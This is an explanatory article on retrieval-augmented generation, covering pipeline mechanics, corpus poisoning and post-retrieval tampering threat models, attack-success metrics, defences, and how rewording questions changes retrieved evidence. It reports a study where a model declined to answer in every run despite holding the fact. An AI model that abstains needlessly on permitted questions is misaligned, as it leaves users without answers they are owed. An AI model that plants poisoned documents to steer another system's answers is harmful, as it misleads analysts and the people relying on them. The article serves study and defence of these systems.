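# Retrieval-augmented generation for analysis: fragility under adversarial inputs and the traceability of conclusions

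## How a retrieval-augmented pipeline produces an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model to answer questions from a collection of documents. A search component finds the passages that best match the question, a program adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Organisations use RAG to answer questions about material that is not in any model's training data, such as case files or internal reports. Because the answer depends on the text the search returns, a small change to the question or to one document, whether accidental or hostile, can overturn a conclusion that the rest of the collection supports.

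In a hypothetical example, an analyst at an electricity regulator must use 4,000 inspection reports to write a briefing on why transformer failures rose in 2025. At ten pages each, the reports total 40,000 pages. That is too much for a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read in one call, so the pipeline has to select what the model reads.

### Preparing the reports

Before anyone asks a question, a program divides every report into passages (also called chunks), short pieces of text that the system stores and retrieves as units. A short passage isolates one fact but may lose the context needed to understand it. For example, "It failed again in March" is useless if the transformer is named only in the previous passage. Longer passages keep that context but also include irrelevant text, so many systems let neighbouring passages overlap. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020),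 in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the technique, divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words with no overlap. At 400 words per page, the regulator's reports would make about 160,000 such passages.

An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) positioned so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The small embedding model that Fasolino (2026) ran on a machine with 8 GB of memory in *In RAG We Trust?* produces 384 numbers per text. An index stores the vectors for searching. Some systems compare the question with every vector in the index, as Korn (2026) did with 2.68 million passages in *Architecture Matters*. Others, including the system of Lewis and colleagues, use an approximate index, which is faster but occasionally misses a good match.

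### Answering one question

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, divide answering a question into five stages: an optional rewriter, an embedder, a retriever, an optional reranker and a generator.

Suppose the analyst types "why more transformer failures last year?" The rewriter, usually a language model, turns this into something easier to search for, perhaps "causes of increase in power transformer failures, 2025". The embedder converts the new wording into a vector. The retriever scores the stored passages against that vector and returns only the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k. If it returns fifty, for example, a reranker can then estimate each passage's relevance to the question more carefully and keep the best five. In prompt assembly, a program joins the standing instructions (the system prompt), the remaining passages and the question into a single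 text. The generator, a language model, reads that text and writes the paragraph for the briefing.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the core of the process in two formulas:

R(q, D) = Top-k( { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, i = 1, …, N )

y = F( q, R(q, D), P )

The question is q, and D is the collection of N passages D₁ to D_N. E is the embedding model, so E(q) and E(Dᵢ) are vectors, and σ is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Top-k selects the k highest scores, and R(q, D) is the set of passages with those scores. F is the generator, P the instruction prompt and y the answer. A rewriter changes q in the upper formula, but the generator normally still receives the user's own question. A reranker acts on R(q, D) before F receives it. D enters the lower formula only through R(q, D), so even an important report has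 no effect on the briefing if it falls outside the top k.

The usual choice for σ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (the products of matching entries, added up) and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each embedding has three numbers and the analyst's question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

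| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moisture in the oil caused nine failures in 2025 | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20/21 = 0.952 |
| 2. Operators doubled the interval between services | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 4 + 3 + 12 = 19 | 19/21 = 0.905 |
| 3. Six substations stopped testing their oil | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8/9 = 0.889 |
| 4. Rules for buying new transformers | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 | 10/15 = 0.667 |

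With k = 2, the generator receives passages 1 and 2. Passage 3, which may explain why nobody noticed the moisture, falls short by only 0.016, so rewording the question could change the result. The ranking also depends on the choice of σ. Korn and Lewis and colleagues use the plain dot product, which favors long vectors. With k = 3, the dot product would include the purchasing rules (10) and leave out the oil tests (8), whereas cosine would do the opposite. Fasolino first scales every vector to length 1, which makes the two scores identical. Both scores measure how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it is true.

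Each stage works on the output of the one before, so a fault in one stage can affect those that follow. If the rewriter adds a restriction the analyst never asked for, the retriever will fetch the wrong passages and the generator will summarise them fluently. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines, using traces that recorded what each stage received and returned. In 37% of the runs at least one stage was faulty, yet more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the pipeline worked. Wrong answers often originated before the generator, since 71% of the 357 runs that gave one had a fault in an earlier stage.

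### Parametric memory and retrieved text

A pipeline with a broken search can still give a correct answer because the generator can also use its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights. Retrieved text sits in the context window for a single call and does not change the weights. The regulator can correct a report, embed it again and get a different answer the same day. Changing parametric memory takes further training.

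An answer does not show whether it came from the retrieved passages or from the model's training. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found that it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In an example from Naveed and colleagues, an employee asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the generator supplies the definition from training. Nobody notices the fault until someone asks about the company's own procedures, which were not in the training data.

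The instruction prompt P can prevent a model from using its parametric memory. Fasolino told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from the supplied context, or else to say that it did not have enough information. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the same set correctly. The test covered only one compressed model and questions about famous people and places, and larger models may follow such an instruction less literally. Still, it shows that a model may decline to answer even when it has the relevant fact.

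### The design of 2020 and present pipelines

Lewis and colleagues combined a retriever called DPR with BART, a generator of 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained the two together on pairs of questions and answers, adjusting the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions, while the passage embeddings stayed fixed. Their generator read each passage separately, alongside the question, and the system then averaged the results:

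p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

Here x is the question and y is the answer. The retriever assigns passage z the probability p_η(z | x), and the generator, using only that passage and the question, assigns the answer the probability p_θ(y | x, z). A variant of the system averaged over the passages separately for each token (a word or word fragment), so one sentence could draw on several passages.

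Engineers today mostly connect models that different companies trained separately and offer as online services. They put all k passages into one prompt, where the generator reads them together. This lets the generator compare passages directly, but it removes the explicit weight, p_η(z | x), that the 2020 formula gives each passage and that anyone can look up. How much each passage counts now depends on the generator's internal computation. Other additions are easier to observe from outside. Lewis and colleagues reported record results without a reranker, whereas *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) lists reranking among the recent improvements. It also describes a move towards "agentic" systems, in which a model chooses its next search based on what it has found so far, instead of following a fixed sequence of stages.

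### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. For example, the reasons the regulator's transformers failed do not depend on how the analyst spells the question or whether someone has altered the reports. In the notation above, a perturbation can change q, D, or the wording of R(q, D) after retrieval. Who makes the change and what they know vary considerably between cases.

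An ordinary user with no hostile intent and no knowledge of the pipeline can alter only the question, q, by wording it differently. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) counts two wordings as the same question if a human annotator would give both the same answer. One of its pairs turns "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" into a chatty request that begins with "Hey". A similarity filter removed rewrites that strayed too far from the original, and in a hand check of 250 questions, 94.67% of the rewrites kept the original answer. The other 5% or so did not, which matters when a reported drop in accuracy is only a few points. *RARE* (2025) covers typing errors, synonyms, changed grammar and irrelevant additions. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 10% or 25% of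 a question's words, producing errors such as "takr place".

**A damaged document.** The damage occurs in D before anyone asks a question, and it isn't aimed at any particular answer. Scanning is a common cause. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) studies optical character recognition, the software that turns page images into text, and separates content errors from inconsistent formatting. A scan that turns 14 failures into 74 would be a content error. *RAGStress* (2026) imitates decay in a collection with four kinds of corruption: false facts, mistyped numbers, contradictions and "relevance poisoning". Each has three levels of severity, so every document has 12 damaged versions. A language model wrote them all, and they may be tidier than real accidents.

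Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in the searched collection to change answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model that most later work adapts. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who runs OpenAI?", and inserts a few texts written for that question. The attacker cannot read the existing collection, and cannot inspect or query the generator. In the "white-box" setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public embedding model. In the "black-box" setting the attacker cannot see those parameters or query the retriever. Tran and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely, for an attacker who can query the retriever and see what it returns, so the label can describe attackers of quite different strength.

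The number of planted texts matters at least as much. Zou and colleagues insert five per question. If the system retrieves five passages, the attacker can supply everything the generator reads. Korn objects that such a test shows whether a model follows a one-sided context, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. Korn instead plants one document and has the system retrieve ten passages. The attacker in Korn's test can write to the collection, perhaps through a wiki page or a shared folder, and knows both the question and its correct answer, but not the design of the pipeline. For the regulator, such an attacker could be a contractor who uploads one false inspection report.

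Fasolino's adversary rewrites passages after retrieval but before they enter the prompt, for example through a compromised cache. This adversary cannot tamper with the generator, the embedding model or the index, and cannot change which passages the retriever selects. The adversary also doesn't need to know how the retriever ranks passages, since the selection has already happened. In Fasolino's experiments, simple rules swap a name, change a number or insert a "not". This setting is narrower than poisoning, which is useful because any harm must arise in the generator.

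### How studies measure the damage

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Recall@k | How often the top k passages contain the correct answer |
| Answer match | Share of answers in which a reference answer appears |
| Exact match | Share of answers identical to a reference answer |
| F1 | Overlap with the reference answer, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer |
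| Fooled rate | Among questions the system gets right on clean inputs, the share it no longer gets right |
| Adoption | Share of answers that contain the false value |
| Abstention | Share of answers that decline to commit |
| Citation faithfulness | Whether the model relied on the source it cites, as distinct from whether that source supports the claim |

Studies define Recall@k differently, so their Recall figures are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues, for example, define it as the fraction of retrieved documents that contain a correct answer, which differs slightly from the definition in the table.

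The definition of attack success rate varies more. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) follows common practice and counts a success whenever the attacker's answer appears as a string in the output, even if the output quotes the false claim to reject it. Korn also requires the correct answer to be missing, and uses a language model to judge both conditions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) also requires that the system did not decline to answer. It separately reports "disruption", which is how often the true value disappeared, regardless of what replaced it.

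The scoring method can greatly change how effective a defence appears. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a published defence, TrustRAG, on 100 questions with one poisoned passage each. By string match, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs both with and without the defence. When a language model judged whether each output endorsed the attacker's answer, the count was 11 with the defence and 35 without it.

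The denominator matters as well. An attack can overturn a correct conclusion only where the system would have reached one, so several studies restrict the attack success rate to questions that the system answers correctly on clean inputs. Korn's results, all with the model GPT-5-mini, show what the restriction does. One of the pipelines assigns each passage to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. It answered only 56.6% of 921 questions correctly with no attack, against 92.4% for a pipeline in which the model directs its own searches. Over all the questions, one optimised document succeeded 51.9% of the time against the debating pipeline and 45.9% against the searching one, an apparent gap of six points. On the questions that each pipeline got right when clean, the rates were 45.5% and 43.8%, too close to tell apart. Most of the gap came from questions that the debating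 pipeline was failing anyway. (By subtraction, the attack succeeded on about 60% of those.)

The restricted rate leaves out cases where an attack moves a system from "I don't know" to a falsehood of the attacker's choosing, even though these cases do real harm. It measures only how often an attack overturns a correct conclusion, which is the right measure for comparing pipelines of unequal accuracy.

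Korn applies a further filter, keeping only questions for which the retriever returned the planted document. In the standard pipeline, a false passage not optimised for search reached the top ten about 61.5% of the time. The attack succeeded on 30.7% of clean-correct questions, and on 49.3% of those for which the retriever also returned the passage. The lower rate is more useful for estimating an operator's exposure to this attack, and the higher rate for studying the generator.

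An earlier version of Fasolino's study calculated the fooled rate by dividing by all runs, but described the result as a share of the clean-correct runs. This error makes a system look sturdier than it is. The corrected rate also counts an answer as fooled if it turns into a refusal. When the tampering reached all three passages, the fooled rate was 72.0%, but only 15.2% of answers contained the false value, while 62.9% abstained. These categories overlap, and across the experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value also declined to commit.

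*RAG-Stress* (2026), a different study from the similarly named *RAGStress*, instead uses questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval as its baseline. It measures how often an edited passage makes the model switch to a chosen wrong answer. This tests whether retrieved text displaces parametric memory. It leaves out questions whose answers exist only in the collection, which the regulator's analyst would mostly be asking.

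Judging a defence also requires a clean run, since a system may produce the attacker's answer by ordinary error. Dahal and Xiong answer each question four times, with clean and with poisoned passages, and with the defence off and on. Their "net reduction" is how far the defence lowers the rate of attacker's answers on poisoned passages. They also report how far it raises that rate on clean passages. In the TrustRAG test, scored by string match, the defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs on poisoned passages and introduced it in 20 others, a net reduction of zero. On clean passages, it added 12 such answers.

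## Why these pipelines are good at combining sources

A pipeline can often combine information from several sources because the generator processes all the retrieved passages in one prompt, along with the question. Explaining a rise in electrical transformer failures, for example, takes more than one inspection report, since one gives the age of a unit and another the result of an oil test. How well the pipeline does this depends on whether the answer is judged on fluency, accuracy or completeness.

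### Reading several passages at once

Generators rely on attention, an operation through which each token draws information from other tokens. For the token it is processing, the model scores every token it can see and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

sᵢ = (a · bᵢ) / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here a is a vector computed from the current token, bᵢ is a vector computed from token i, and d is the number of entries in each. The model then mixes the content of the tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this through many layers. The formula does not mark where one passage ends and the next begins, so a token in one report can use information from a token in another. In most current generators, a token can use only earlier text, but the answer comes last, so it can use everything before it.

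Suppose the analyst asks whether a known defect could explain the failure at Northgate substation, and the retriever returns two passages:

- **Passage A:** "K-40 transformers built before 2010 have a tank seal that lets in moisture."
- **Passage B:** "The Northgate transformer, which failed in March 2025, is a K-40 built in 2007."

"Northgate" in the question matches passage B, which supplies a model and a year. "K-40" in passage B matches passage A, which supplies a defect and a condition. Since 2007 is before 2010, the condition holds, and the generator can write that the Northgate transformer was built with a seal that lets in moisture. Neither passage states this. (Inside the model the steps overlap and need not follow this order.)

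The same mechanism lets the model match different wordings. If one inspector writes "water in the oil" and another writes "moisture ingress", the model represents the two phrases similarly and can treat them as the same cause. Summarizing nine such reports applies the same process to more passages.

### Two earlier ways of joining passages

The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues read passages one at a time and averaged the resulting answer probabilities, so it could not make the Northgate inference in this way. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 given passage A alone and 0.2 given passage B alone. With equal weights the average is 0.15, and no choice of weights can raise it above 0.2. A generator that reads both passages together can give the correct answer a probability higher than 0.2.

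The variant that averaged separately for each token could at least assemble a list. When asked to write a quiz clue for "Hemingway", it relied mainly on one document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, it relied less on any particular document, apparently because the generator had learned the rest of the title in training.

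The retrieval system clearly outperformed closed-book models, which answer using only what is stored in their parameters. On Natural Questions, its answer exactly matched a reference answer for 44.5% of questions, against 36.6% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from the retrieval system and one from its generator without retrieval. They judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the generator's in 7.1%. Both tests compared machines only with each other, on short outputs, so they are weak evidence about synthesis.

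Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced a compromise called Fusion-in-Decoder. It uses a model with two parts, an encoder that reads and a decoder that writes. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder attends to all the results at once. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) writes this as:

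a = D( [E(p̃₁); …; E(p̃ₙ)] )

E is the encoder, D the decoder, a the answer, and p̃ᵢ is passage i combined with the question. In the Northgate example, the encoder processes the two K-40 passages separately, so the decoder has to connect them. The order of the passages makes no difference, because the encoder does not record it.

Separate encoding also saves computation. With 100 passages of 250 tokens each, encoding them jointly compares 25,000 tokens with one another, or 625 million pairs per layer. Encoding them separately needs 100 × 250², or 6.25 million. This let Izacard and Grave use many more passages than was usual. Going from 10 to 100 passages improved accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, whereas most systems that copied their answer out of a passage peaked at 10 to 20. Their larger model, with 770 million parameters, reached 51.4%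 on Natural Questions. Some of the gain from adding passages may come from a better chance of including the one passage with the answer, rather than from combining several.

### Questions about a whole collection

Joint reading helps only with passages that reach the prompt. "What are the main themes in these 4,000 reports?" has no best-matching passage, and the top ten would be an arbitrary sample. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed GraphRAG for such questions. It does most of its reading before anyone asks anything:

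1. A language model goes through every passage and extracts entities (such as people, places and companies), the relationships between them, and factual claims.
2. A program merges the results into a graph, with entities as nodes and relationships as edges.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and those into smaller communities.
4. The language model summarises each community, using summaries of the smaller ones where the full detail does not fit.

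To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and scores each draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It discards drafts that score 0 and combines the highest-scoring of the others into a final answer.

Edge and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with methods that cover the whole collection, using podcast transcripts of about 1 million tokens and news articles of about 1.7 million. A language model wrote 125 broad questions for each collection, and another judged pairs of answers. The whole-collection methods won 72% to 83% of comparisons with ordinary retrieval on comprehensiveness. Their answers also contained more factual claims, 31 to 34 each compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary retrieval, which is consistent with the judge's ratings. Ordinary retrieval gave more direct answers.

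The graph accounts for less of the advantage than the name suggests. One of the whole-collection methods used no graph and summarised the source text in batches. The judge slightly preferred most of the graph versions to it, but the claim counts showed no significant difference. The graph clearly reduces how much text the model has to read when it answers a question. Answering from the top-level summaries of the podcasts took about 27,000 tokens, compared with just over a million for the source text. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often the methods fabricated claims, so a longer list of claims could include more false ones.

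A later, much smaller comparison also favours graphs, though weakly. Agosti, D'Errico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RAG approaches for Question Answering*, tested six designs on four documents and 180 questions. Graph-based retrieval generally had the best balance of scores from a model judge. A simpler method, which retrieves small chunks and adds the text around them, did well on broad conceptual questions. The design that put all four documents in the prompt was at a disadvantage because its score for context relevance, one of three that made up the total, was set at 0.5 by convention.

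### Fluency, accuracy and coverage

"Good at synthesis" can mean that an answer joins its sources into a coherent account, that its statements are true, or that it includes the sources that matter. The Northgate answer could be coherent and still fail on the other two counts. If the generator writes that moisture *caused* the failure, the sentence reads well but claims more than the two passages support. If a third report, outside the top k, records that engineers replaced the seal in 2019, the answer is faithful to its passages but misleading because it omits the replacement.

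Current systems are strongest on fluency. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) tested "deep research" products, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The leading systems scored above 8.5 out of 10 for coverage, insight and following instructions, but the products did less well in a separate check of individual statements. OpenAI's product averaged about 46 checkable statements, of which 35 were right, 3 wrong and 8 unverifiable. Perplexity's made 61, of which 36 were right, 9 wrong and 16 unverifiable. Across all the systems, unverifiable statements outnumbered wrong ones, so a reader is more likely to meet a weakly supported claim than an error.

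Model judges may also favour fluency and stylistic completeness over rigour, as cautioned in *Toward an integrated animal–human nutrition intelligence via agentic retrieval-augmented language models*, which used one to compare answers about ten research papers. This is a reason to treat the GraphRAG win rates as evidence of how comprehensive the answers appear.

Eleven human experts separately rated the accuracy and comprehensiveness of answers from *DeepER-Med* (2026), a medical research system, and three commercial competitors. They rated 77 of DeepER-Med's answers highly accurate, against 69 for the best competitor, and also gave it higher scores for comprehensiveness. The system's developers ran the test, which did not include answers written by doctors for comparison.

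*Human researchers are superior to large language models* compares language models with a human standard, a published review of a prostate cancer therapy. The models had to search for eligible articles, then extract data from the 18 articles in the review. The paper concludes that the human researchers did better, but the answer key for the extraction task was the human review itself, so a model could at best match the researchers on that task.

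The largest measured shortfall is in coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that checking a report's statements cannot reveal this shortfall, because the report is not penalized for facts it leaves out. Measuring coverage takes a reference list of what the report should contain.

For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took their list of target papers from 72 highly cited surveys of language model research, which together cite 3,815 papers. They gave seven deep research products the topic of each survey and counted how many of the cited papers each product found. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92%. Three newer agents found at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers. Two good surveys of the same topic would not cite exactly the same papers, so 100% is not a realistic target, but missing three quarters is still a large gap.

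Zhang and colleagues also tested organisation on its own, by giving models the experts' papers and asking for a hierarchy of topics. For ten of the surveys, two people did the same task from scratch. Their hierarchies resembled the published ones more closely than the models' did on all ten, by 13 points on average after adjusting for the models' shallower hierarchies. On a simpler measure that considers only which papers are grouped together, the models agreed with the published survey more than the two people agreed with each other. Models therefore seem competent at grouping related papers but weaker at building the larger structure that a survey needs.

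Huang and colleagues built their reference list from Wikipedia instead. Each of their 144 tasks has a hidden tree of linked topics, and a judge checks whether the report covers each link. Breadth measures how many main branches a report covers, and depth how far it follows them. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of the two:

S = √(B · D)

A report that scores 0.8 on breadth and 0.2 on depth gets 0.4 overall, below the ordinary average of 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, at 57.04%. Experts rated 72 of the reports, and their rankings agreed well with the scores. No human wrote a report for comparison, so how a specialist would score is unknown.

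That percentage also depends on which model compiles the list. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the original tasks and criteria. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of them, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score fell from 56.84% to 40.20%. The 57% is more useful for ranking agents than for estimating how much of a subject a report covers.

Much of the shortfall seems to arise before the generator starts writing. In *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), commercial deep research systems could browse and use tools, but they did not consistently write better surveys than simpler, controlled workflows. One likely reason is that a system restricted to a list of approved papers may still fail to open or read them all. Even if a briefing integrates its ten passages well, the regulator can't conclude from this that the system retrieved the right ten.

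### Where retrieval adds little

Some questions need reasoning more than additional facts. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) compared Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and MedGemma, a version of the same size with further medical training. Each model answered 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both with about three passages from a collection of medical explanations and without any passages (the closed-book condition).

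| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Right only with retrieval | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 questions | 145 questions |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 questions | 148 questions |

Neither change from retrieval is statistically significant (p = 0.56 and p = 0.16). Without retrieval, medical training added a highly significant 6.8 points. Buskila suggests several explanations: the exam questions depend on weighing findings, the collection was not authoritative, small models may struggle to use extra text, and MedGemma may already have learned most of the material. The result covers one exam, one collection and one size of model, and earlier work found larger gains with bigger models.

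The last two columns matter more here than the averages, which can hide large effects on individual answers. Turning retrieval on changed whether Gemma 3 was right on 301 questions, nearly a quarter of the set, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Random variation explains little of this, since each setup gave the same answer on over 99% of repeats. The two conditions used slightly different instructions, which may account for some of the changes.

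### How one passage can affect the whole answer

The attention formula gives one reason for this sensitivity. If each passage were a single token, three passages with scores of 2, 2 and 0 would get weights of 47%, 47% and 6%. A fourth passage with a score of 3 would get 56% and reduce the first two to 21% each, although their text has not changed. A real model computes many such sets of weights, and a high weight does not always mean a large influence on the answer, but in every set each passage's weight depends on the scores of all the others in the prompt.

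A new passage can also change what the others imply. If the retriever adds the report that engineers replaced Northgate's seal in 2019, passages A and B remain true but no longer support the conclusion. A good reader would want a genuine report to have this effect, but a forged one would enter the prompt in the same way.

The averaging system of 2020 limited this effect. If ten passages had equal, fixed weights, rewriting one could shift the probability of an answer by at most 0.1. But averaging also prevented inferences like the one about Northgate. Joint reading removes the limit, so any one passage can change how the generator uses all the others and therefore change the whole answer.

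<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: OpenScholar is left out although the brief asks for it. The research tool refused its 2026 Nature page as "not to be used", and it is unclear whether that bar also covers the preprint. If it covers only that page, the preprint's results belong under "Fluency, accuracy and coverage". -->

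## How a reworded question changes the evidence retrieved

People who want the same fact rarely word the question the same way, and the embedder turns each wording into a slightly different vector. This shifts every passage's score a little, but the evidence can change abruptly because top-k selection is discontinuous. The generator receives the k highest-scoring passages in full and no others, so an arbitrarily small change in the question's vector can replace one passage with another if their scores are close enough.

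### How far a question can move

Suppose every vector has length 1, so that cosine similarity is simply the dot product. Let q be the embedding of the original question, q′ the embedding of the reworded one, and δ the distance between them. For any passage p:

|q′ · p − q · p| = |(q′ − q) · p| ≤ |q′ − q| |p| = δ

The inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and p has length 1. So no passage's score can rise or fall by more than δ. A lemma in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) also shows this.

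At worst, the passage at rank k loses δ and the passage at rank k+1 gains δ, which narrows the gap between their scores by 2δ. If the original gap is larger than 2δ, the retrieved set cannot change, because every other passage in the top k starts at least as high as rank k and every other passage outside it starts no higher than rank k+1. If the gap is 2δ or less, the set is not guaranteed to stay the same. *PAGR* (2026) proves the same result for a search over a knowledge graph, and recommends reporting the gap between ranks k and k+1 as well as the scores.

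In the regulator's example, the question had the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the retriever returned two passages. Suppose a colleague rewords the question and its embedding becomes (2, 1.1, 1.8).

| Passage | Cosine, first wording | Cosine, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moisture in the oil caused nine failures in 2025 | 0.952 | 0.963 |
| 2. Operators doubled the interval between services | 0.905 | 0.890 |
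| 3. Six substations stopped testing their oil | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| 4. Rules for buying new transformers | 0.667 | 0.674 |

The two questions' vectors, scaled to length 1, are only 0.069 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.998, yet the second question retrieves passage 3 instead of passage 2. The first briefing would probably give the longer service interval as the cause, while the second would give the missing oil tests, and each would cite a genuine report.

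The original gap was 0.016, so the guarantee covered only moves shorter than 0.008. This limit is cautious because the scores of similar passages tend to rise and fall together. A move of length δ can change the gap between two particular passages a and b by at most δ|a − b|. Passages 2 and 3 are 0.31 apart, so no move shorter than about 0.051 could have swapped them.

Real rewordings can move a question's embedding much further than that. Cao and colleagues accepted a rewrite if a separate embedding model gave it a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original. If the retriever's own embeddings of the two questions had a similarity of 0.7, δ would be 0.77 and the guarantee would need a gap of 1.55, which no realistic ranking has. The bound explains why rewording can change the evidence, but how often this happens has to be measured experimentally.

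There is some reason to expect small gaps between similarity scores. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows that the cosine similarities of random vectors cluster around zero, with a typical spread of 1/√m for vectors of m numbers, or about 0.05 when m is 384 and 0.02 when m is 3,072. But the experiments used synthetic data, and a trained embedding model does not place texts at random, so the formula should not be used to predict the gaps in a real index.

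A wide gap between scores is useful evidence that a search worked, but not proof. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested whether scores could separate successful from failed searches on questions that need reasoning. A measure based on the gap between scores had an AUROC of 0.724, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top score alone, which some popular RAG software compares with a fixed threshold, had an AUROC of 0.583. *PAGR* also points out that an embedding model with a systematic bias can be perfectly stable, returning the same wrong passages for every wording.

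### What ordinary rewording costs

Cao and colleagues measured how much rewording questions worsens results, using two retrievers, nine generators of 2 to 72 billion parameters and four question datasets. For each kind of change, they altered 5,000 questions per dataset. They used a language model to make questions less formal, harder to read or more polite, and programs to add typing errors or translate questions into Afrikaans and back.

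The largest loss in Recall@5 was 40.41%, when Contriever, the older retriever, was given informal versions of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches. This is a relative loss, from 0.25 to about 0.15. ModernBERT Embed, the newer retriever, lost 15.55% on the same test. Averaged over all the tests, Contriever lost 16.7% and ModernBERT Embed lost 13.3%. Round-trip translation reduced Recall@5 by 19.56% on average and typing errors by 18.51%, but politeness reduced it by only 6.48%. Length does not explain the pattern, since the translated questions were about as long as the originals and the informal ones were nearly 14 tokens longer.

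Some of the translation loss may not count as fragility. In one published example, translation changes "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey" in a question about the ship. A person might guess what was meant, but the rewrite has misspelled the one word that identifies the ship.

Most of the missing passages had dropped lower in the ranking, which is consistent with the boundary argument. With typing errors, Contriever's loss was 22.2% in the top five but 12.0% in the top 100. Retrieving more passages therefore recovers some of the evidence but also gives the generator more irrelevant text.

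On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, rewording reduced answer accuracy by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. The pipeline uses the question both to search and to answer, so a bad wording can harm either step. If the two losses were independent, retrieval would have to remove roughly 13% of the answers that the generator would still have got right after rewording (0.892 × 0.868 = 0.775), though this is only a rough split. Making the questions informal barely affected the models working alone but reduced accuracy with retrieval, which supports the idea that errors carry over from the search.

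Both figures are relative to each system's own starting point, so a retrieval pipeline can lose a larger share of its correct answers than a model without retrieval and still answer more questions correctly. The comparison therefore does not show that retrieval does more harm than good.

The measured loss also depends on the scoring method. With the largest Qwen model, informal wording lowered the answer-match score on MS MARCO by 20.72%, but the loss was only 4.05% when a language model judged the answers. Much of the larger drop may have come from correct answers phrased in different words. Round-trip translation on PopQA reduced correct answers by about a third under both methods (33.68% and 35.60%), so that result is much more reliable.

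Larger generators helped with only some kinds of rewording. From the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 72-billion-parameter one, the performance loss on hard-to-read PopQA questions fell from 22.35% to 16.25%, but the loss after translation rose slightly, from 32.89% to 33.68%.

Cao and colleagues also tried two common additions to the pipeline on PopQA. The first was HyDE, a form of query expansion in which a language model drafts a hypothetical passage answering the question and the system searches with the draft's embedding. With ModernBERT, HyDE improved retrieval by 2.61% on most reworded questions, but worsened it by 11% on translated ones and 5.43% on the originals. A plausible reason is that a draft built on a misspelled name carries the mistake into the search.

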